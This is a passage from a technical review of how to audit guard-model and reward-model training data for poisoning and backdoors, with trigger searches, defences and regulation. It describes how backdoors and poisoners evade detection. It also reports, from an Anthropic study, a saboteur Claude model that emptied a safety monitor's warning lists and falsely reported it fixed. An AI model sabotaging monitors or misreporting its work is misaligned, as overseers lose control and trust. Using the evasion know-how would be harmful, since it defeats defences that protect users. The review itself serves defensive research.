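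| Sentence structure | 55–99% | 9–56% |
| Writing style | 96–99% | 42–67% |

SCOUT usually weakened a backdoor without removing it. It did worst on backdoors triggered by writing style, as one would expect from a method that examines single words. It increased training time by 18.98% to 32.33% (23.86% on average), so a developer could reasonably run it on every version of a classifier.

Afane and colleagues report how well the backdoor worked after filtering, but not how many of the deleted examples were bad or how many bad ones remained, which is what an auditor most needs to know. SCOUT's threshold is a percentile, so it always flags some words, even in clean data. If the threshold were the 99th percentile and 20,000 words were common enough to count, it would flag 200. One result also looks like a mistake. On a set of medical symptoms, a classifier's ordinary accuracy rose from 79% to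 94% after filtering, while four other defences lowered it.

The running example contains 32 corrupted examples. At the lowest poisoning rate tested, it would contain about 1,650, and nobody has reported a test at the lower rate. The low share may matter less to SCOUT than to clustering, because each word's average covers only the examples that contain it. A trigger word that appears in 32 "harmless" examples and almost nowhere else could still stand out if the temporary classifier had learned it.

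### Searching the trained model for a trigger

An auditor can also insert many strings into harmful requests and see which change the classifier's verdict. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such searches work on about 800 language models with known backdoors. Some were safety classifiers that labelled harmful requests "safe" when the trigger was present. The searchers had the model's weights and knew which behaviour they were worried about, but they had neither training data nor a clean model for comparison.

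Gradient search, which alters a string step by step to make the unwanted behaviour more likely, found strings that work as general jailbreaks but never recovered a trigger.

Testing a list of single tokens one by one did better. The team inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In some of the misses, the model had barely learned the backdoor. But the team had added the true trigger to the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training, and a real auditor would know neither the trigger nor the position. There are also too many longer triggers to try, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 16 billion two-token sequences.

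False alarms were a serious problem on some of the safety classifiers. On one built from Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger ranking first was not evidence of a backdoor. On one built from OLMo-3-7B, the trigger ranked 23rd. The search worked well on three others, where the trigger changed 83% to 100% of verdicts and no string had a comparable effect on the matching clean models. Even when the search cannot identify a backdoor, it is worth running, because a classifier that changes its verdict for almost any string is unfit for use.

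Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate triggers from general jailbreaks. They measured how strongly small changes to an input affect the link between the model's parameters and a behaviour such as refusing. Planted triggers weakened this link more than most jailbreak strings did. When they kept only strings that reduced the measure to 80% or less of its normal value, they removed most false alarms and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper gives no counts for this, and its methods section uses a cut-off of 70%. It defines the measure for refusals and for attitudes expressed in a text, but not for a classifier's verdict.

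An auditor who holds the training data has a large advantage over the searchers in this study, because if the backdoor came from the data, the data must contain the trigger or something close to it. The auditor can take words and short phrases that occur in at least a few examples labeled harmless and insert them into harmful requests that the guard model normally catches. If a phrase changes most of the verdicts, the auditor can look up the training examples that contain it and use attribution to trace the resulting failures.

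### Comparing the model with an earlier version

Some hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase and appear whenever the model does a certain task. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for these by comparing a fine-tuned chatbot's outputs with those of the model it was built from. The auditor needs no training data or weights.

The auditor starts with a list of 141 tasks, such as writing a short verse, and up to 30 prompts for each. It runs the old and new models on the same text and picks the three tasks on which their next-token probabilities differ most. It then generates many answers to those tasks with each model. If a word or phrase of up to six words appears in at least 60% of the new model's answers and in none of the old model's, the auditor reports poisoning.

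Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 bad ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. Many of the rest had learned the planted behaviour only weakly. Of the 53 Llama models that showed the behaviour in at least 60% of their answers, the method found 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

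Narrowing the list to three tasks was essential. When the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes which phrases a model uses most, and one false alarm came from the words "make sure". The more tasks an auditor checks, the more of these changes turn up.

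The list of tasks matters even more. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from it, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. A poisoner could also escape detection by varying the wording of the planted content.

The study covered only tasks with open-ended answers, and a guard model's one-word verdict contains no phrases to compare. The first stage is easier to adapt. An auditor could give the current guard model and its predecessor the same requests, covering every subject in the policy, then read the requests whose verdicts changed. This would show a fault introduced by the latest data, but not one that both versions share. It would also miss a backdoor unless the requests happened to contain the trigger.

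### What no search can rule out

Better tools will not remove all of these gaps. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature. In one experiment, they added hats to pictures of cats and kept the labels correct, and the model became more likely to label any picture with a hat as a cat. In ImageNet, a large public collection of pictures, a tennis ball works as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

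A guard model might learn from worksheets in its training data that a worksheet heading means "harmless". Even an auditor who holds all the training data could find only that the model relies on the heading, not whether a school or a saboteur supplied the worksheets, because the data would look the same in both cases. For most purposes the auditor doesn't need to know, because the developer has to fix the problem either way.

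The argument relies on examples from image data, not a general proof, and an auditor usually does know something about the data. Reviewers can use the written policy to recognise a harmful request labelled "harmless" without any theory of features. Bad examples are hardest to find when every label is correct.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows how an auditor could check for corrupted training data if they knew every alteration an attacker might use as a trigger, and if these alterations never changed the correct label. The auditor trains a classifier to give the right label under all of them. With enough corrupted examples in the data, no classifier can do this and also fit every training label, so a failure to fit reveals the corruption. If training succeeds, the resulting classifier is robust to those triggers. But nobody can list every phrase or style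 that might serve as a trigger for a guard model.

A different result sounds more alarming. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a dishonest trainer can build a classifier whose backdoor no efficient test can detect. They give two versions:

| | Tests that only query the model | Tests with the weights and training data |
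|---|---|---|
| Which classifiers | Any | Two simple kinds of network with random features |
| What the proof assumes | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems in cryptography or statistics are hard to solve |
| What the trainer tampers with | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |

In the second version, the auditor has the training data, but it contains no corrupted examples, so the result has little bearing on an audit of the examples themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through the data would probably be detectable with spectral methods. Those methods did poorly in later tests, so this is less reassuring than it was in 2022.

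The proof matters most to a developer who buys a guard model or builds one on a downloaded model, because inspecting the data cannot rule out a backdoor in a model that someone else trained. A developer who trains the model from the start can choose the random numbers independently and have a second person repeat the run. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive the further training that real neural networks receive.

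### What to write down before reporting a clean result

Every search in this section can miss a backdoor. A report that the data is clean should therefore state the conditions each search needs to find one.

| Search | Assumptions behind a clean result |
|---|---|
| Test results sorted by subject | The failure needs no trigger, and the tests include enough requests on its subject |
| Self-influence | The bad examples are isolated, or early checkpoints are available |
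| Clusters and spectral method | The bad examples are a large enough share of their group and lie far enough from the rest at the chosen layer |
| SCOUT | The trigger is a word that appears often enough, and the auditor chose the right label |
| Look-up of strings | The trigger is on the list and works at the position tested |
| Comparison with an earlier version | The earlier version is sound, and the list of subjects includes the right one |

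The report should also identify who trained the model and who chose the random numbers. If the auditor can't confirm that the model was trained on the data under review, searching that data reveals little about the model.

Auditors can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. They can plant 20 groups of 32 bad examples, each in its own copy of the data and with a different trigger, and run the full search on every copy. If the search finds all 20 groups, its true detection rate for faults like these is probably at least 86%. They also need to run it on clean copies to count false alarms. The developer can then report that the search would probably have found a group of 32 examples that share a phrase, but that nobody has tested it on smaller groups or other types of trigger.

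## Removing suspects, retraining and limiting the damage

Attribution and searches for hidden faults both produce a list of suspect examples, but a high rank on the list does not show that an example did any harm. To find out, the developer has to remove the suspects and retrain the classifier.

### The retraining test

Suppose the auditor in the running example has found the trigger, written 200 harmful requests that contain it, and listed 60 suspects, all labelled "harmless". The developer then trains the classifier on three versions of the data:

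1. All 33,000 examples.
2. Everything except the 60 suspects.
3. Everything except 60 other examples, picked at random from those with the same label and subjects as the suspects.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Five runs per version, at an hour each, take 15 hours in total. If every run without the suspects misses fewer of the 200 requests than every run without the random examples, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce that pattern only once in 252 tests. With three runs per version, chance would produce it once in 20. Every run should start from the original base model, not the faulty classifier, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

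Retraining on all the data shows whether the failure was due to chance in one training run. Removing random examples shows how much losing any data changes the model, and that change can be large. When Reddy and colleagues removed a random 20% of a chatbot's fine-tuning data, the success rate of one automated attack rose from 47.7% to 52.0%. The random examples need the same label as the suspects because deleting only "harmless" examples tends to make a guard model flag more inputs of every kind.

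For the same reason, counting missed requests is not enough. The developer should set the new classifiers' thresholds so that they all flag the same share of ordinary harmless traffic. The developer can then compare the classifiers' false negatives on the 200 requests and on other harmful requests, and their false positives on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Result | Likely explanation |
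|---|---|
| The failure goes away without the suspects but not without the random examples, and false positives hold steady | At least some of the suspects helped to cause it |
| It shrinks equally without the suspects and without the random examples | Losing data made the difference, whichever examples went |
| It shrinks without the suspects, but false positives rise | The suspects include sound examples that kept the model from flagging too much |
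| It persists in every version | Other examples, or the base model, can sustain it without the suspects |
| It goes away even with all the data | The faulty classifier came from an unlucky training run |

If the failure persists without the suspects, they may still have contributed to it. In the ridge example with λ at 10, a harmful request with the trigger scores −0.52 when all 32 corrupted examples are in the training data. If the suspects include only 16 of them, removing those raises the score to −0.23, and the guard model still lets the request through. The developer should therefore compare scores as well as verdicts. If removing the suspects changes the scores no more than removing the random examples does, the developer can clear the suspects, unless a much larger undiscovered group is hiding their effect.

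An auditor can fix a failure without finding every cause. In the ridge example, removing 23 of the 32 corrupted examples raises the score to 0.05, just enough for the guard model to catch the request. Nine corrupted examples remain, and adding two more in the next update would let the request through again. A classifier trained on clean data would score the request at 1, so a score barely above the threshold is a reason to keep looking, starting with whoever supplied the 23 examples.

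### What deletion has achieved

Jiao and colleagues tested deletion on the chatbots from their comparison of attribution methods. For each combination of three chatbots and three sets of unsafe data, they removed the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS, a gradient-similarity method, and retrained. They used GPT-4o to measure the share of harmful requests that each chatbot fully complied with. That share fell by 4 to 18 percentage points in eight of the nine cases and rose by 3 points in the other.

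Some of that improvement is probably due to chance. In five of the nine comparisons, the retrained chatbot did at least as well as one that had never trained on unsafe examples, even though the retrained chatbot's data still contained at least 36 of them. Jiao and colleagues averaged five rounds of answers, which does not show how much the results vary between training runs. They also did not remove random examples as a control.

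They also removed the 30 examples that WildGuard rated most unsafe. WildGuard had been better than LESS at finding unsafe examples. But removing its choices left a higher rate of compliance than removing LESS's in all nine comparisons, so the examples that looked worst had apparently not done the most damage.

Reddy and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled experiment. They started with Tulu 3, the public fine-tuning collection, and deleted about 188,000 examples, the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They named the remainder SafeTulu and trained four chatbots on it, with three seeds each. For comparison, they also trained on all of Tulu 3, on Tulu 3 minus a random 20%, and on Tulu 3 minus the 20% that a language model judged least safe. The table shows how often an automated jailbreak attack succeeded.

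| Chatbot | All data | Random fifth removed | Judge's choice removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu did best on every chatbot, but removing a random fifth of the data accounted for 2 of the 4.7 points gained on the largest one. The success rates of a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, fell by 3 to 7 points. The chatbots did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and refused harmless requests about as often.

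On Llama 3.2 1B, the attack's success rate fell steadily as Reddy and colleagues removed up to 20% of the data, but at 40% it was back at 39.0%, slightly above where it had started. They suggest that removing 40% took out data that had been supporting the chatbot's safety.

### Hard examples that a guard model needs

Even the 20% cut removed 41% of Tulu 3's WildGuardMix examples and 39% of its examples from WildJailbreak, another safety collection. One of the deleted WildJailbreak examples was a plain refusal of a criminal request. The chatbots withstood these losses, but a guard model might not, because it learns from its hardest correct examples where harmless requests end and harmful ones begin.

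Questions about household chemicals could be scored from 0 (plainly harmless) to 10 (plainly harmful). A simple guard model puts its boundary halfway between the highest-scoring example labelled "harmless" and the lowest-scoring one labelled "harmful". If those are at 4 and 6, the boundary is at 5, and the model misses a harmful request at 4.8. Attribution would rank the harmless example at 4 as a leading suspect because it helps set the boundary.

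If the auditor deletes that example and the next harmless one is at 2, the boundary moves to 4. The model now catches the request at 4.8, so the failure looks fixed. But the model also flags every harmless request between 4 and 5, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

Comparing the results with those from random deletions would not expose this mistake, because random deletions would rarely remove the example at 4. The average false-positive rate might not expose it either, if few people ask such questions. The developer needs a separate test set of harmless requests close to the boundary. It also helps to have a person read each suspect example before it is removed and normally keep those with correct labels.

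### Correcting labels

When an example's label is wrong, the developer can correct it instead of deleting the example. A corrected example pulls the model in the right direction, so the auditor doesn't have to find as many corrupted ones. In the ridge example, the developer would have to delete 23 of the 32 corrupted examples to bring the score above zero, but correct only 12. If the auditor finds 16, deleting them leaves the score at −0.23, while correcting them raises it to 0.24.

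When the auditor is wrong about a suspect example, changing its label does more harm than deleting it, because the change adds a corrupted example to the data instead of just losing a sound one. If 41% of the labels on a list of suspects are wrong, flipping them all without reading the examples creates more errors than it fixes.

Min and colleagues tried automatic label flipping on their two reward models with planted faults. They flipped the labels that attribution ranked as most harmful, up to 1.5 times the number they had planted, and retrained the models. They then measured how often each model preferred the better answer, which was the shorter or less flattering one in the target pairs and the longer or more flattering one in the opposite pairs.

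| Fault and training labels | Target pairs | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length, with planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Length, after the most flips | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Length, original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |
| Flattery, with planted errors | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| Flattery, after the most flips | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Flattery, original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% |

Flipping gained 14 and 16 points on the target pairs and lost 7 and 6 on the opposite ones. For length, it mostly shifted the reward model's preference rather than improving its accuracy, which rose only from 47% to 49% over both groups of pairs. Even the reward model trained on the original labels scored 49%, no better than chance. The flattery result is more convincing, with a rise from 64% to 70%, but it is based on only 321 pairs.

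Both gains on the target pairs are probably too high, because Min and colleagues used the same pairs to choose which labels to flip. An auditor should choose the labels with one set of pairs and measure the gain on another. Min and colleagues also did not flip random labels for comparison. After repairing a reward model, the developer has to retrain any chatbot that learned from its scores.

### Rewriting answers

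The developer can also keep a request in a chatbot's training data and replace the answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared this with deletion on the same examples. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most strengthened a behaviour and the 2.5% that most weakened it. They then deleted either group, doubled its weight or rewrote its answers, and did the same to random examples. They kept the order of the data fixed across runs.

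The main test was whether four chatbots would decline to answer questions that have no known answer. Deleting training examples or giving them extra weight had no reliable effect and sometimes pushed a chatbot in the wrong direction. Rewriting examples had the intended effect consistently, and the effect generally grew with the number rewritten. On OLMo2-7B, rewriting raised the share of unanswerable questions that the chatbot declined from 47% to 63%, compared with 50% when the rewritten examples were chosen at random. However, precision, the share of its refusals that were justified, fell from 77% to 68%.

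Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows scores from three of their ten tests, and higher scores are better in each.

| Change to the training data | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench, harmful prompts | XSTest, harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 84% | 52% |
| Delete examples that weaken refusal | 78% | 83% | 52% |
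| Rewrite examples that weaken refusal | 83% | 84% | 37% |
| Rewrite examples that strengthen refusal | 88% | 86% | 25% |
| Rewrite random examples | 80% | 84% | 50% |

The change that improved safety the most also halved the chatbot's XSTest score, so the chatbot had become much too quick to refuse. The apparent improvement on a set of harmless WildJailbreak prompts may reflect more refusals, because scores in that column fell sharply when the researchers trained the chatbot to comply.

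Rewriting worked best on examples that already supported refusal, so a successful rewrite doesn't show that the original examples were at fault. An auditor can delete suspect examples to test whether they caused a failure, and correct or rewrite examples to repair it.

The answer in a guard model's training data is usually just the label, so rewriting it means correcting the label. If the label is already right, as with the harmless chemistry worksheets that share a heading, the developer can write harmful requests under the same heading and label them "harmful", so that the heading no longer predicts the label.

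### Training that tolerates bad examples

Some bad examples will escape every search, so a developer may want a classifier that gives the right verdict anyway. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Assign each training example to one of several parts, using a hash (a fixed calculation) that depends only on that example.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part, with a fixed seed and a fixed order of examples.
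3. Give each new input to all the classifiers and take the majority verdict.

An inserted or deleted example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 51 classifiers vote 40 to 11 that a request is harmful. Fourteen insertions or deletions can at worst make the vote 26 to 25, which leaves the verdict unchanged, but a fifteenth could reverse it. An edited example counts as one deletion and one insertion, possibly in different parts, so it can change two votes, and the verdict is guaranteed to survive only seven edits.

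The guarantee also applies when the developer's data is already corrupted. If up to 14 of its examples were inserted, a classifier built in the same way from the clean data would have returned the same verdict. The developer does not need to know which examples those are. But the guarantee covers only one verdict at a time, and that verdict may still be wrong.

The winning verdict needs a lead of at least 64 votes to tolerate the 32 corrupted examples in the running example. With 101 parts, the vote must be at least 83 to 18, and each classifier learns from only about 327 of the 33,000 examples. More parts allow a larger lead but weaken each classifier, so close votes become more common.

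The method can guarantee more on easier tasks. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the verdict would withstand more than 500 inserted images on handwritten digits, but only nine on the harder CIFAR-10 images. If an attacker can change only labels, every classifier can safely learn from all the examples without their labels and take labels only from its own part of the data. With this change, the guarantee on CIFAR-10 covered more than 300 flipped labels for the same share of test images.

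Examples can be assigned to parts by origin instead of at random. If 22 annotators each labelled 1,500 examples and each annotator's work forms one part, a hostile annotator can change only one vote, however many labels they corrupt. A vote of 17 to 5 would then withstand five hostile annotators. Similarly, keeping all the translations and paraphrases of one synthetic example in the same part stops one mistake from changing many votes.

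Later work kept the principle but let the parts overlap. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee needs only a limit on how many classifiers each example can affect. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller pieces and sends each piece to several classifiers.

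*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the method's guarantees to models that write text, and also tests the method against an actual attack that altered 10% of a preference data set. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single OLMo-1B model, depending on the target and the sampling settings, and at most 3% of the time when 20 models voted on each token. A vote among 20 models can guarantee a verdict against at most ten inserted examples, so the method protected the model against far more corrupted examples than its guarantee covers.

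That fits the evidence that a backdoor needs a certain number of examples. If the 32 corrupted examples were split at random among 101 parts, about 73 parts would contain none of them and most of the others would contain just one. A classifier trained on only one or two of them is unlikely to learn the trigger.

The main practical drawback is having to run 51 or 101 classifiers on every request. That would be hard to justify for full-sized guard models, but small probes that all use the same chatbot's activations would add little computation. The guarantee would cover only the examples that the developer divided into parts. If all the classifiers start from the same base model, a backdoor in that model could change every vote.

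### Classifiers that read the policy

A developer can also reduce the risk by using less training data for the task. Some classifiers receive the written policy together with the text they judge, so the developer can change the policy without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the CourtGuard debate system work this way.

Suleymanov and colleagues compared CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard with conventional guard models on eight test sets. Without any fine-tuning, the best version of CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy, roughly matching WildGuard, the best conventional model, at 86%. gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 82% and Llama Guard 4 averaged 77%. When the researchers replaced the safety policy with one on Wikipedia vandalism, CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly.

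The 32 corrupted examples could not affect a classifier that never trained on them. But a classifier that reads a written policy still inherits whatever its base model learned, from data the developer usually can't inspect. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that models debating safety from their own knowledge alone can drift towards their base model's general idea of safety. To counter this, CourtGuard makes the models cite the written policy. Its results depended little on the base model, averaging 87% with GPT-OSS-20B and 86% with Llama-3-70B. Judges built on the same two models, but given one simple prompt instead of a debate, averaged 83% and 63%. The gpt-oss-safeguard model also had specialised training, which could contain corrupted examples too.

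The policy also needs protection, because one altered sentence could change many verdicts, but a person can read all of it, which is rarely practical with 33,000 training examples. A debate among several models takes much more computation than one pass through a guard model, so a developer might run the debate only on a sample of traffic and have people read the cases where its verdict differs from the guard model's. Those cases could reveal a fault in the guard model's training data, if the base model does not have the same fault.

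## Whether these audits should be standard practice

A developer who has seen a guard model fail has a reason to search its training data. Most developers have seen no such failure, so they will search only if doing so is routine, and few rules require it.

### What laws and guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on training data, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or migration. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of these systems to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, which must be as free of errors as possible. The Commission's *Article 15* also requires them to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning. The EU has postponed both duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December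 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Neither article mentions guard models or reward models. A guard model on an ordinary chatbot would usually fall outside both. But if a company builds a chatbot that screens job applicants, the guard model is part of a high-risk system, so the rules should cover its training data. A reward model is a harder case because it isn't part of the finished system, but Article 15 also covers tampering with "pre-trained components used in training", which arguably includes reward models. It won't be clear how regulators interpret this wording until the rules apply.

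A separate EU code of practice covers the models behind services like ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to check training data for signs of tampering, as a defence against insiders. They must also test how well their safety measures work under attack, and the chapter's examples of such measures include filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

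The code therefore covers guard models and tampering, but it doesn't state that the check for tampering extends to a guard model's data. The case for including reward models is stronger, because the check is meant to prevent sabotage of the main model's training, and corrupted reward scores would be a form of such sabotage. The duty has two exceptions. Signatories may replace the check with another measure that achieves the same aim, and the security commitments don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

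In the US, the most detailed advice is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning and includes human-feedback data among the targets. Much of its material on poisoning concerns classifiers in general. NIST recommends access controls and records of where data came from, and warns that cleaning the data works less well against small, stealthy attacks. It also describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack discovered after release to the training examples responsible, much as attribution does.

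The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) gives more specific instructions in guidance written with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises developers to keep training data in a signed database that people can add to but, where feasible, not delete from. Anyone who changes an example should sign the change. If the database fails its security check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit everything. The guidance mentions data for fine-tuning and for learning from human feedback, so it covers both kinds of classifier.

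Two pieces of the NSA's advice would not help much in the running example. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, which does little if the harm depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, and the clean data lacks the trigger. The other is to treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack, but a backdoor may not change performance until someone uses the trigger.

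Three US states have passed laws on large developers of advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The California and New York laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the Illinois law is similar. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these duties directly concerns classifier training data, though a developer could describe checks on that data in its framework, and an Illinois auditor could then ask about them.

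| Rule or guidance | Force | Guard model's training data | Reward model's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Probably covered inside a high-risk system | Arguably covered if it trained a model in such a system |
| EU code of practice | Binding on signatories only | Unclear, though they must test the guard model | Probably covered |
| NIST's classification | Voluntary | Covered by general advice on classifiers | Named as a target |
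| NSA's guidance | Voluntary | Covered as fine-tuning data | Named |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Binding on large developers | No specific duty | No specific duty |

### What developers disclose

Published accounts of guard models describe quality checks, such as Anthropic's filtering of its synthetic data and the human review of samples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. These checks are meant to catch honest mistakes, not tampering. Bowers and colleagues planted corrupted examples in the data for one of Anthropic's classifiers, but their experiment measured how vulnerable the classifier was, not whether its real data was clean.

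OpenAI has been fairly open about two faults in its reward signals, which led its models to flattery and to mentions of goblins. It gave both accounts after the behaviour had reached users.

Companies may check more than they publish. Signatories of the EU code must describe their safety measures, and the limits of those measures, in a report to the EU's AI Office before they release a model. Companies also have some reason to keep their checks secret. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that attackers find it harder to get bad data past a filter if they don't know how it works. A developer could still publish the share of planted errors that its checks caught without explaining how the checks work.

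### Why check when nothing seems wrong

A guard model's training data is small enough to check in full. Banerjee and Aarne show how much harder this is for a large chatbot. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would need to plant about 287 million poisoned tokens for enough to get past the filter, but that is only 0.00029% of the training data.

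If the developer in the running example had an equally good filter, an attacker would have to submit about 32,000 bad examples for 32 to get through. That would nearly double the size of the data set, and somebody would notice. Real filters do worse against examples that an attacker has chosen carefully, so the attacker would need fewer than 32,000. Even so, the same filter protects a data set of 33,000 examples far better than one of 100 trillion tokens.

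The possible harm is large compared with the size of the data. One guard model may screen every conversation on a service, so one fault can affect every user. A fault in a reward model can also spread to the chatbot trained with it.

People have tried to corrupt deployed classifiers before. NIST describes several large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter around 2016. In another case, poisoned samples led VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to misclassify a family of ransomware. Both systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied, as a guard model does if its developer updates it with recent attacks. Neither case proves that anyone has poisoned a guard model, and there is no public record of how often developers have checked for poisoning.

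### What an audit of behaviour can catch

Many developers would rather test the finished model than search its data. In January 2026, Anthropic measured how well its own tests work. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it from an audit, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs.

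Bowman classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. He put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm Anthropic at more than 97%, and put it at less than 50% for each harmless model.

In one of the conversations, a user asked a saboteur model to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was working again. Anthropic uses Claude models to write training data and research code, so an AI model with bad aims could have the same opportunities to damage a classifier as a hostile employee.

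The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations individually, but they didn't stand out in its average scores and final summaries, which also covered many milder kinds of misbehaviour. The agent would have succeeded alone if the two harmless versions had behaved as well as the public Sonnet 4.5, but they misbehaved unusually often. Bowman found the incriminating conversations by reading those with the highest scores. Auditors of training data have the same reason to read individual findings as well as an overall score.

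The test left out most of what matters for a classifier's training data. The saboteurs acted openly in a setting that the auditors knew to test, and none waited for a secret trigger. Bowman judged the models by their behaviour and did not search their training data. Part of the evidence came from models stating their aims in their reasoning, but a guard model that returns a one-word verdict has no reasoning to inspect.

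Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that does slightly poor work to be much harder to catch, because its failures look like ordinary mistakes. The failures of a guard model that misses one kind of harmful request would look similar. Access to the training data can help in such cases. In Egler and colleagues' tests of auditing agents, agents that could read the data detected far more harmful fine-tuning jobs than agents that could only question the models.

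### Proposals for tracking and filtering data

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to store training data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, require more than one person to approve changes, and log every filter and transformation. Each synthetic example should be labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Data from outside suppliers should get extra scrutiny, although suppliers do not yet have a good way to prove that their data is sound.

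Banerjee and Aarne also want to protect the filters that screen training data. Someone could corrupt the data that trains a filter, and the weakened filter would then let bad data into a much larger model. A guard model used as a filter can fail in this way, so a fault in its small training set could affect a chatbot that never trained on that set. They suggest that several people approve each change to a filter, and that developers plant known bad examples to check that the filter still catches them. They would also split the work so that no insider understands the whole pipeline, though they acknowledge that this could lower productivity and give too much power to the few people who do understand it.

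Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary NIST standards to compulsory audits, so that companies can choose protection to suit their risks. The standards would have three levels, based on the attacker's resources. The lowest would protect against criminal groups and insiders with up to $1 million, and the highest against states prepared to spend nearly $1 billion. They also propose exercises in which experts attack consenting companies' systems. By the third year, these exercises could become compulsory for some government contractors.

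Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, is mainly about AI systems that secretly serve one person or group. It describes three degrees of protection:

- Under Plan C, the company only audits the trained model.
- Under Plan B, it also ensures that nobody can swap a widely used model for another one.
- Under Plan A, it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, so that it can filter the data before training or search it afterwards.

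The note's author suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C, but gives no evidence from inside those companies. The author also thinks companies are more likely than not to reach Plan A before such attacks could be catastrophic, because advanced AI would speed up the engineering.

Most of Plan A is possible now for guard models, because 33,000 examples fit on a laptop. Protection against swapping matters just as much for them, since an audit is useless if someone can replace the classifier afterward. The developer should therefore check that the hash of the model in use matches that of the audited one.

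Forethought also proposes contests between two teams. One team commits to a set of detection methods, and the other tries to get a harmful model past them. When the attackers succeed, the defenders improve their methods and the contest starts again. Guard models suit these contests because each round needs only a short training run. The note suggests that companies may need to keep some details of their audits secret, since attackers who can practise against an audit have a large advantage.

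### Reasons against routine audits

Restricting access probably takes less work than auditing. A company can limit who edits the training data and require a second person's approval without reading any examples, so it makes sense to start there. But access controls do nothing about honest mistakes, faults in a public data set or a generating model that misapplies the policy, and these may be more common than sabotage. Access controls can also slow legitimate work. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many security measures cause enough friction to deter companies from adopting them, so a developer should choose controls that staff will not be tempted to bypass.

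The argument against requiring attribution is stronger. The studies discussed earlier did not trace a guard model's mistakes to its own training data, and a method that does well on one data set can do badly on another. A law that required a particular method might commit developers to the wrong one. Regulators could instead ask developers to show that their audit, whatever method it uses, finds deliberately planted faults. That would also encourage the missing research on attribution in guard models.

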